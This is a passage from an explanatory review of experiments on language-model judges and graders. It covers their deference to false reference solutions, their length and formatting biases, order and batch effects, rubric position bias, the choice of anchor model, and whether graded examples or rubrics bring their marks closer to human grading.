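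### Obedience and deference

The prompt told the models to mark by comparing the answer with the solution and to "be strict about what earns credit". A model that rejected a correct answer for not matching the false solution was therefore partly following its instructions. But the prompt also told it to give credit for a correct alternative method, so the instructions did not require it to ignore the physics.

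Only the false-solution prompt demanded strictness, so comparing it with the prompt without a solution does not isolate the effect of the false solution. Such wording can have a large effect on its own. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) found that a short "strict grader" introduction raised the average error of 14 out of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. Three of the models stopped grading.

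Comparing the correct and false solutions avoids this problem, because Yeadon and colleagues used the same instructions with both. The committee's error was 0.233 higher with the false solution, and only the solution's content can explain this gap. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if the prompt described the solution as a guide that might be wrong.

Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step lowered its error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253, and the gap between false and correct solutions from 0.257 to 0.187. A related model that reasons by default did no better than the original, with an error of 0.391 and a gap of 0.266. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that this model may have used its reasoning to elaborate on the comparison with the solution instead of checking the physics.

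### Judges that ignore the reference

Judges can also fail in the opposite way. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges factual questions with either the original reference answer or a false one. The answer to be judged matched one of these two references, so each question had four combinations. The judge was supposed to accept an answer if it matched the reference in the prompt, even if that reference was false.

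Many judges could not do this reliably. On a set of science questions, replacing the reference with an unrelated answer of the same type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so Llama must also have accepted many true answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

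Judges mainly erred by rejecting false answers that matched the false reference. This error nearly disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, and it was less common for facts that change quickly, for which a model is less likely to have a firm answer. Judges therefore seem to follow a reference more readily when they have no firm answer of their own. This may be why false solutions affected the physics marks so strongly, since many of those questions required a calculation and the models had to give a mark without reasoning first.

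The two experiments also have opposite scoring rules for a correct answer that contradicts a false reference. Yeadon and colleagues count rejecting the answer as an error, while Lee and colleagues count accepting it as an error. GPT-5's near-perfect score and GPT-5.2's large error on the physics questions may therefore reflect the same tendency to follow the reference.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt, but this did little to teach it the rule. Across four sets of questions and two kinds of false reference, the examples changed the gap in accuracy by between −4.4 and +4.6 points. A more direct instruction worked better, reducing the gap on the science questions with unrelated references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. If the examples contained only true references, the judge couldn't have learned from them what to do with a false one.

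A judge's own answer can mislead it too. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question before judging someone else's answer. This helped when the judge's own answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge used it as a reference and could mark down correct answers.

### Length, layout and wording in judged answers

Graders also penalise harmless differences from a correct solution. According to *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), models marked down answers for using different file names or paths from the reference solution, even when students had correctly created those files in an earlier question. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model sometimes gave a lower rating when a student's proof took a very different approach from the instructor's. These are individual cases,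 but they show models treating one correct solution as a template.

Yeadon and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they gave models correct solutions. With the solutions added, the five models unanimously gave full marks to 2 worthless answers, down from 13, but they unanimously gave zero to 12 fully correct answers, up from 9. The numbers are small, but they would make sense if a solution helps a judge spot wrong results and also makes it less tolerant of different wording or rounding.

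Experimenters have tested the effects of layout and length by changing the judged answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five judges to compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The share of verdicts for the formatted answer exceeded the share for the plain one by 0.10 for GPT-4o and by 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four judges. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

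To test for length bias, Soumik had five models choose between answers and padded versions of them. Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five also usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated copy. The complete answer was also longer, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would have passed this second test. The test is therefore informative only for judges that don't favour length, though Soumik takes it as evidence that the models' preferences can't be reduced to length alone.

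*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this problem by crossing length with correctness. Some pairs contain a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and others contain the reverse. In the hardest pairs, the correct answer is just a final result, while the wrong one is a long, seemingly persuasive chain of reasoning.

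Labels about an answer's origin also affect verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to everyday questions. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when the prompt dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% when the dates were swapped. It also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as coming from an unknown source.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added completely irrelevant information to the prompts of judges that assess safety, and most judges' performance hardly changed. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because performance is an average.

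These experiments show that judges have preferences about length, layout and authorship, but not that they learn these preferences from an example. The evidence that a model can pick up a style or a meaningless phrase from examples and apply it to later items comes from classifiers, mostly older models given several examples and no rubric. Judges plausibly do the same, but this is an inference. By contrast, *SciEx* measured whether judges repeat an example's grade, and Yeadon and colleagues measured whether judges defer to a false final answer, although they used a reference answer.

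The crossed design can also guide the choice of examples. In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of student answers that are close in meaning but have different grades, and add explanations of why each answer earned its grade and not the one above or below. Features that both answers share, such as length or vocabulary, then can't explain the difference between their grades. They report that this improved grading over the usual method of choosing examples by similarity, especially in borderline cases. The method requires at least two examples, because a single graded answer provides no contrast.

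## Experiments on order and on the item used for comparison

When a prompt contains two or more examples, their order can affect the verdict. Even a single example can go in different places, such as before the rubric or directly before the judged item. Order also matters when a judge grades many items in one prompt, which people often do to save money. If the teacher pastes in thirty answers and asks for thirty marks, the model's mark for the first answer is already in the text when it marks the second. The first answer therefore serves as an example, although nobody selected it as one.

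### The order of chosen examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) gave models the same examples in different orders. Some orders produced accuracy close to the best results of the time, while others produced accuracy no better than random guessing. An order that worked well for one model often failed for another. Recency bias is one likely reason, since changing the order can change which label comes last.

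Examples can also make a judge less sensitive to order. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Adding a few example judgments to the prompt raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate and that the examples might introduce new biases.

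### Threshold priming in batches

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the first documents in a batch affect the scores of later ones. The judge rated how well each document answered a search query, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", on a scale from 0 to 3. For each of ten queries, the experimenters did the following 20 times:

1. They drew four or eight documents that human assessors had rated 2, and put them at the end of the batch.
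2. They drew one block of documents rated 3 and another block rated 0.
3. They placed each block in front of the same final documents and had the model score the whole batch.

The prompt contained no scores, so the model could use only the texts and its own earlier scores. The table shows how much higher or lower the final documents scored after the highly relevant block than after the irrelevant one, averaged over the ten queries.

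| Judge | 4 documents, then 4 | 4 documents, then 8 | 8 documents, then 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

Most of the shifts are contrast, whereas most experiments with visible scores found assimilation. The two blocks differ by 3 points, so GPT-4's largest shift corresponds to a pull of about −0.26. Psychologists call this contrast effect threshold priming, and earlier research had found it in human assessors, who rated documents more generously after seeing irrelevant ones.

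According to the abstract, the effect appeared regardless of the model and the batch, but Llama 2 70B showed it only in the shortest batches. In the longest batches, it gave the final documents significantly higher scores after the relevant block on five queries and significantly lower scores on two, so its average shift was nearly zero even though scores moved in both directions. Even GPT-4 showed assimilation on one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, in two of the three set-ups.

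The prompt defined each score in absolute terms, so the documents around a given document should not have affected its score. But the experiment can't show which block shifted the scores, because there was no condition without a block. In the longest batches, GPT-4's average was 2.06 after the irrelevant block and 1.29 after the relevant one. The first average is much closer to the human rating of 2, but this doesn't show that irrelevant documents make GPT-4 a better judge, because all the final documents had the same human rating and the experiment couldn't test whether GPT-4 ranked them correctly.

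### Personality prompts as a remedy

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by giving the judge a personality. They had a language model write instructions for ten personalities, such as high openness or low neuroticism, and added them to the judge's prompt one at a time. The judges were GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and the documents came from 49 search queries. For each personality, the experimenters counted how many of eight set-ups had a smaller difference between the two blocks than with no personality.

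Low neuroticism worked best overall, reducing the difference in six of the eight set-ups for every judge. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5.

The personalities themselves were probably not responsible. For the smaller Llama model, high neuroticism helped in eight set-ups and low neuroticism in six, while high openness helped in seven and low openness in six. If opposite personalities have the same effect, the cause may be the extra text.

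A smaller difference is also not necessarily an improvement, since a judge that gave every document a 2 would show no priming. The follow-up did not test accuracy, and it counted how often a personality helped without reporting by how much. It also used the absolute size of the difference, so its results can't distinguish contrast from assimilation in the Llama 3 models.

### Sequences of decisions

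Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, studied sequences of admission decisions. The model played an admissions officer and decided on invented students one after another, with all earlier profiles and decisions still in the conversation. The same students appeared in several orders. For each student, the experimenters compared the admission rate across these orders with the overall rate:

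d = |student's admission rate − overall admission rate|

They averaged d over all students. They took a high average to mean that the model was confident, because the model then treated each student much the same in every order. The averages were 0.36 for GPT-3.5, 0.25 for GPT-4, 0.20 for Llama 2 13B and 0.08 for Llama 2 7B.

These numbers are hard to interpret because they also depend on the share of students the model admits. Suppose a model is perfectly consistent and admits a share s of the students. The admitted students are at distance 1 − s from the overall rate and the rejected ones at distance s, so the average is 2s(1 − s). That is 0.42 if the model admits 30% of students, the rate given as typical in the prompt, but only 0.20 if it admits 11%. A low value can therefore come from a strict model that is unaffected by order. The measure also doesn't show the direction of any order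 effect.

An experimenter can find the direction of the effect by fixing the earlier decision. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses this design. The model sees one student already marked as admitted or rejected, then judges another.

Echterhoff and colleagues also unintentionally showed how strongly examples can change a weak model's judgments. In a separate test, they asked models either whether to admit a student or whether to reject them, and the wording affected the decisions. To counter this, they added an example of the same student under both wordings. Llama 2 7B, which had admitted almost nobody, then admitted almost everybody (99.6% with one wording and 100% with the other). GPT-4's admission rate rose by only about 5 percentage points, while GPT-3.5's fell by 24 points with one wording and 17 with the other.

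More recent judges show contrast in such sequences. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one prompt, and repeated this with 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Part of this gap of 6.4 points could be simple arithmetic. Every batch contained each proposal once, so an acceptance usually meant that one of the better proposals was gone and the remaining ones were slightly worse on average. If the judge always gave each proposal the same verdict, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding's statistical model avoids the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal separately. In its simplest form, it is

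P(accept) = σ(quality + β × previous verdict + batch effect)

where σ is the logistic function, the previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and the batch effect allows the judge to be stricter in some batches than in others. The estimate of β was negative for Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so all three were less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. For Gemini only the last verdict mattered, while for Claude the last three did.

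### Other items in the batch

The experiments above test for a shift in one direction. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead measures how many verdicts change when an item moves to a different batch. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 items in random batches of 25. In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's short answer correct when the answer was alone in the prompt, partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third.

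For harmful comments and short answers, a new random batch changed 11–22% of the accept-or-reject decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, changed at most 8.4%. For star ratings of reviews, which were much easier to judge, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6–15% of their decisions on the two harder tasks.

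The judges' ability to separate good items from bad ones hardly changed, which seems hard to reconcile with so many changed decisions. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model similar to the margin model for Yes-or-No verdicts. Suppose the judge's underlying scores follow a normal distribution, half of the items are above the threshold, and the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores. The share of decisions that differ between two batches is then

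arccos(1 − D) / π

If the batch accounts for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of the decisions change, and if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% change. Small shifts in the scores can therefore change many decisions near the threshold while leaving the overall ranking almost the same.

The order of the neighbouring items and the item's own position accounted for most of the effect. Which items shared the batch explained only 11–22% of the variation between batches. When an item came first, before the judge had written any verdicts, reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions, compared with about 10–12% in later positions.

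Xie and Alanwar also tested the influence of earlier verdicts and of the neighbours' texts separately. They stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict, replaced part of what came before, and let it continue. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch while keeping the texts changed 7–23% of decisions on the two harder tasks, and swapping in the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. Both the content and the verdict of an unplanned example therefore affect the model's decisions.

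### What decides the direction

One possible explanation is that a visible score pulls verdicts toward it, while a text of clearly different quality pushes them away. In the threshold-priming experiment, the prompt contained no scores and the blocks were as different in quality as possible, so we would expect contrast. The DeepSeek judge described earlier also fits this explanation, since its scores moved toward those of weak reference answers but it gave fewer top marks next to an excellent one. A scored example contains both a text and a score, so a small average pull could be the result of two larger effects that nearly cancel out.

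This is a guess that no experiment described here tests directly. A direct test would label the same irrelevant documents 0 in one prompt and 3 in another, then do the same with the relevant ones. Xie and Alanwar's swaps are similar to this test, but they show only how many decisions changed, not in which direction.

The explanation also can't account for all the results. Both Temkit and Li and Ding studied sequences of yes-or-no verdicts, but Temkit found mainly assimilation and Li and Ding found contrast. The earlier verdicts in Temkit's conversations were mostly the same, so a judge could infer from them what answer to expect. Li and Ding's judges wrote their own verdicts on a mixed set of proposals, and may have kept the number of acceptances reasonable, as a funding panel would. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires similarly tended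 to avoid long runs of the same decision.

The item being judged also matters. In Temkit's experiment, judges moved toward the prevailing verdict when it was also correct for the item, but stayed close to the evidence when the item clearly called for the opposite verdict. Temkit calls this second pattern "contrast", but "resistance" is a better term because the judges did not overcorrect.

### Order within the rubric

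Even a judge that sees only one item reads a list of possible scores, and it may favour certain positions in that list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for this bias. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

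When judging summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, no single rubric order would be neutral for all judges.

When a judge scores several criteria at once, their order also affects the scores. Moving a criterion such as coherence within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that a small judge gave more lenient verdicts when it scored all criteria in one call, and that how much more lenient depended on the criterion's position. A stronger judge's verdicts changed much less.

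Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of the score options affects which answer wins. They ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once using scores from the rubric's usual order and once using scores averaged over ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15–41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores from a single order often tie two candidates and averaging usually separates them.

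Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong position bias. For those judges, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, was the most effective change to the prompt and reduced the position bias by about a third. Examples that cover the whole scale may therefore reduce position bias, even though a single example can introduce a different bias.

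### The choice of a single comparison model

Many leaderboards rank language models by having a judge compare their answers in pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, so some benchmarks compare all models with a single opponent. Researchers call this opponent the anchor, but it affects the ranking differently from the anchors discussed so far.

Suppose four models each answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares their answers with those of one opponent. The table shows how many comparisons each model might win.

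| Model | Wins against a very strong opponent | Wins against an average opponent | Wins against a very weak opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 2 | 80 | 99 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 99 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 98 |
| D (worst) | 0 | 20 | 97 |

The average opponent clearly separates the four models. Against the very strong or very weak opponent, one or two lucky wins could change their ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for such comparisons, one comparison gives p(1 − p) units of information about a model's strength, where p is that model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.02 when p is 2%, so the uneven match needs roughly 13 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

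Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this loss on a benchmark of 750 prompts. They used each of 22 models in turn as the sole opponent and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field, gave the most accurate ranking, with about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The strongest model, o3, gave the least accurate ranking, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Very weak opponents also gave poor rankings.

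The reason is the same as in the table. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts could not show which of the others was better. When two models were each compared with o3 on the same prompt, the judge gave them different verdicts only 45% of the time. The figure was 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative opponent.

The judge could answer every comparison correctly and still produce a poor ranking. Unlike an anchoring example, the opponent is part of the question, so a judge that was immune to anchoring would have the same problem.

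The choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When every model faced every other, Kendall's correlation with a human ranking varied by 0.18 across the five judges. For any one judge, it varied by 0.18 to 0.31 depending on the opponent. Even with a good opponent, models of similar quality are hard to tell apart. Detecting that one of two models wins 55% of the prompts on which their verdicts differ requires about 617 such prompts. That means roughly 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

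## Tests on work that people have graded or screened

Most of the experiments so far changed something in the prompt and measured how the verdicts shifted. For teachers and other users of LLM judges, the more practical question is whether examples bring a judge's verdicts closer to those of the people it is meant to imitate. Researchers have tested this on essays, exam answers and scientific papers that people had already graded or screened. Such tests can show that a prompt with examples works better than one without, but they seldom show why, because examples add texts, marks and length all at once.

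### Five marked scripts for physics essays

Yeadon and colleagues, who ran the tests with false solutions, also tested marked examples on physics essays. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people independently gave each of 60 scripts a mark out of 100, and the average of their marks served as the human mark. The experimenters set aside five scripts as examples, spread from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks.

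Five models marked the other 55 scripts in three ways: without guidance, with the human markers' marking scheme, and with both the scheme and the five marked examples. In the table, the mean and standard deviation describe individual marks. The error and correlation compare the committee's mark, which is the average of the five models' marks, with the human mark. The first row gives the average error and correlation between two human markers.

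| Marker | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, scheme and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples reduced the committee's error from 12.9 to 3.2 marks, far more than the scheme did, and made every model more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro graded most harshly without guidance, and its error fell from 25.1 marks to 3.4 with the scheme and examples. The scheme alone lowered GPT-5.2's error from 11.0 to 8.7 but raised Grok 4.1's from 9.6 to 14.5.

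The 6.8 marks that separated two human markers are too lenient a standard for the error of 3.2, because that error was measured between averages, and averaging removes much of the random variation in the marks. A better comparison is with the error of a judge that gives every script the human mean of 66.3 without reading it.

We can estimate this judge's error from the published figures. According to Yeadon and colleagues' measure of agreement, only about 3.5% of the variance in individual human marks came from differences between scripts. Averaging five markers leaves that part unchanged and divides the rest by five:

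variance of the human mark ≈ 0.035 × 6.1² + (0.965 × 6.1²) / 5 ≈ 8.5

The standard deviation is therefore about 2.9, and if the marks follow a normal distribution, their average distance from the mean is about 2.3. By this estimate, the judge that doesn't read the essays would be more accurate than the committee and than any of the five models, whose errors with examples ranged from 3.0 to 5.9.

By the same estimate, the five examples had marks between about 61 and 71. They thus showed that even very good and very poor scripts received marks close to the average, which would explain why the models' marks rose and became less spread out.

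### How well any judge could have ranked the essays

The examples did not improve the committee's ranking of the scripts, but the human marks were too inconsistent for much of an improvement to show. Two marks drawn at random from the overall distribution would differ by about 6.9 on average, almost exactly the average difference between the real markers.

Averaging five markers makes the human mark somewhat more reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k markers, where r is the reliability of one marker, gives

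reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (5 × 0.035) / (1 + 4 × 0.035) ≈ 0.15

Even a judge that scored every script at its true quality would have an expected correlation of only √0.15, or 0.39, with the human mark. A judge as good as one human marker would reach about 0.07. Distinguishing 0.07 from zero would require about 1,500 scripts, and the experiment had 55. The 95% interval for the correlation of the committee with examples runs from −0.22 to 0.28, so the committee was probably not a perfect judge, but it may have been as good as a typical human marker.

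Yeadon and colleagues also conclude that the result doesn't show language models are inherently poor at judging essays. It doesn't show that examples harm a judge's ranking either, since the correlation was already close to zero without them.

People gave the AI-written essays in the collection nearly the same average mark as the students' essays (66.4 and 66.2). The models gave the AI-written essays lower marks than the students' essays in nearly all conditions, so they were responding to some consistent difference that the human marks don't reflect.

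### How far the examples moved the scale

With the scheme alone, the models' mean was 12.7 marks below the human mean. The examples raised their mean by 10.4 marks, 82% of the way to the human mean. This is much more than the pull of at most 0.17 in Yoshida's experiment with English essays.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yoshida measured the effect of swapping one correctly marked example for another, which should barely change a good judge's marks. The physics experiment measured how much a judge learns from a set of correct examples about a scale it had misjudged, so a good judge's marks should change a lot.

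Yeadon and colleagues didn't test a single example, but a simple model gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose the judge's scale is a weighted average of its default scale and the one the examples imply, with each example counting as independent evidence. The weight on n examples is then n / (n + k), where k is the number of examples that would carry as much weight as the default scale. A weight of 0.82 on five examples implies that k is about 1.1, so one example would have a weight of 1 / 2.1, or 0.48. A single example with a typical mark would therefore have raised the mean by about 6 marks. The true effect could be larger if additional examples add little, as Temkit found with earlier verdicts.

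It is also unclear whether the models needed the example essays at all. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the essays and telling the models only that the average mark is 66 and most marks fall between 60 and 72. If this reduced the error just as much, the benefit of the examples would come entirely from their marks.

### Essays on which people agree

To find out whether examples improve ranking, researchers need work that people grade consistently. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) used school essays from ASAP, a widely used collection. For one task, students gave their opinion on the benefits of computers and were marked from 1 to 6. For the other, they wrote a story about patience and were marked from 0 to 15. On the first task, the two human raters' marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.72. Pearson correlation measures how closely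 two sets of marks follow a straight line.

The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Without examples, both were too harsh. On the computer essays, the average score was about 4.3 from people, 3.6 from Llama and only 1.9 from GPT-3.5.

Kundu and Barbosa then tested examples on 100 computer essays and 200 stories, with equal numbers at each mark they included. GPT-3.5 received two examples, one with a low mark and one with a high mark. Llama received only one example because it did not respond to prompts longer than about 2,500 tokens. The table gives the correlations with the first human rater, and the correlations with the second rater show the same pattern.

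| Judge | Computers: no example | Computers: with examples | Patience: no example | Patience: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, one example | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The judges were different models, and GPT-3.5 had much more room for improvement, so this doesn't show that two examples help and one doesn't. Llama's marks were also sensitive to other small changes in the prompt. When the prompt gave the students' school grade instead of an example, Llama's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.71 on the computer essays and rose from 0.46 to 0.59 on the stories. The changes after one example were no larger overall, so they may have little to do with what the example contained.

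GPT-3.5's improvement could come from better judgement or from the shortcut described earlier, in which a judge learns from an example to reward length. Human marks for the computer essays had a correlation of about 0.74 with the number of words, so a program that only counted words would have matched them better than GPT-3.5 did even with examples. Before GPT-3.5 saw any examples, its marks had a correlation of only 0.20 with length.

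A high-scoring essay is usually longer than a low-scoring one, so the pair of examples may have taught GPT-3.5 to give longer essays higher marks. After the examples, its marks also became more similar to Llama's, which were already strongly related to length. This evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would be to give GPT-3.5 a short example essay with a high mark and a long one with a low mark, and see whether it still improved.

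### Short answers from the same question

Examples of answers to the same question can set the scale and also show what a correct answer contains. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, tested this on three collections of short answers that people had graded. The prompt contained the question but no rubric or reference answer. They compared prompts with no examples, five random graded answers to the same question, or the five graded answers most similar to the one being judged.

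The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The error is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 100. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| Collection | Correlation: none | Random | Similar | Error: none | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Communication networks | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
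| School science | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

Unlike in the physics essays, the correlation improved along with the error. A uniform change in generosity can't produce this.

However, each correlation covers a whole collection of questions, so it may have increased even if the judge didn't get better at comparing answers to the same question. Suppose three answers to an easy question deserve 80, 90 and 100, and three answers to a hard question deserve 20, 30 and 40. A judge that learns each question's typical mark from the examples, and gives every answer that mark, would give 90 to all three easy answers and 30 to all three hard ones. The correlation would be 0.96, although the judge doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones on either question. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would avoid this problem.

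The advantage of similar examples over random ones also has two possible explanations. The judge may learn from similar answers which details matter, or it may just copy their marks. Copying would often work well, because nearly identical answers to the same question usually deserve nearly identical marks. To find out how much the judge adds beyond copying, researchers could compare it with a program that averages the marks of the five most similar answers.

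Similar examples did not always help. On the networking questions, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, had a correlation of 0.81 when given random examples and 0.78 when given similar ones. This test used only 200 answers, so the difference may be due to chance.

### One example, two examples and a reference answer

*SciEx* tests the effect of a single example more directly, using lecturer-graded answers to university computer science exams. It compared prompts with no examples, one example and two examples, each with and without a reference answer. The examples were random answers to the same question, to another question in the same exam, or to a question in a different exam. The table gives the correlation with the lecturers' grades on questions without images, averaged over these three sources.

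| Judge | No reference: no example | One | Two | Reference: no example | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4V | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

A single example helped most when the judge was weak and the prompt had no reference answer. With a reference answer, the average gain was at most 0.03, and GPT-4V did slightly worse with one example than with none. A graded example and a reference answer may give the judge some of the same information, such as what the examiner expects and how long an answer should be. But an example from a different exam also helped all three judges when there was no reference answer. Such an example can't reveal the correct answer, so part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps information about the grading scale.

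Copying grades probably limited the benefit of examples from the same question. GPT-4V often repeated the grade of such an example, and it scored 0.607 without one, 0.605 with one and 0.672 with two. This fits the earlier finding that copying became less of a problem with more examples.

### Examples with and without a rubric

In the bioinformatics course described earlier, examples alone made the grading too lenient, and a rubric alone made it too strict. The details of *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* help narrow down the reason. For each of 36 questions, the judge decided which of one to four criteria an answer satisfied. The prompt contained up to ten graded answers, chosen to represent different combinations of satisfied criteria about equally.

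Most students did well, averaging 92% on the questions classed as easy, for instance. Because of the selection method, weak answers therefore made up a larger share of the examples than of the class's answers. If the judges had picked up the pass rate from the examples, as the label-prior account suggests, they should have become too strict. They became too lenient, more likely because the examples didn't make clear what an answer had to include and the judges scored unclear cases in the students' favor.

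The results by question type support this. Examples alone worked well on simple questions but noticeably worse on hard and open-ended ones. The paper suggests that answers to simple questions resemble one another, so a few examples cover most of them, while answers to hard questions vary too much for ten examples to represent. A rubric states the requirement directly and can apply to answers unlike any of the examples.

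The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the teaching staff had refined it using the same answers they later used to test the judges. Zhao and colleagues used no rubric in their short-answer experiments, but they did test one on four questions that asked for mathematical proofs. Adding this seven-part rubric to prompts that already contained five similar examples significantly improved GPT-4o's grading on two of the questions.

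### Screening papers for a review

A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question. The reviewers first screen titles and abstracts, often tens of thousands of them, then read the full text of those that remain. If a judge wrongly includes a paper, someone has to spend time reading and rejecting it, but if it wrongly excludes a relevant one, the paper is left out of every later stage and the reviewers may never notice.

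Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested 22 open models on a review about automating literature reviews. In their hand-labelled sample of 2,000 abstracts, only 52 were relevant, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 97% of the time. They therefore used the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of included papers that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant papers that the judge includes):

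F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The same formula in terms of numbers of papers is

F2 = 5 × found / (5 × found + 4 × missed + wrongly included)

A missed paper thus counts four times as much in the denominator as a wrongly included one, and it also reduces the number found. If there are 50 relevant papers, a judge that finds all 50 but also includes 50 irrelevant ones scores 250/300, or 0.83. A judge that finds 40 and includes no irrelevant ones scores 200/240, also 0.83.

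Zabaleta and Lin gave the models two or five example abstracts, of which 0%, 50% or 100% were relevant. Overall, prompts with examples did no better than prompts without them. Their results for individual models are slightly more favourable to examples, perhaps because these don't average over the same mixes of examples. The table shows the average of those results for three versions of the instructions.

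| Instructions | No examples | Two examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| With inclusion criteria | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| With inclusion and exclusion criteria | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Stating both kinds of criteria raised the average by 0.11, more than twice as much as adding five examples to any version of the instructions did. As in the bioinformatics course, stating the criteria clearly helped more than giving the judge examples to infer them from.

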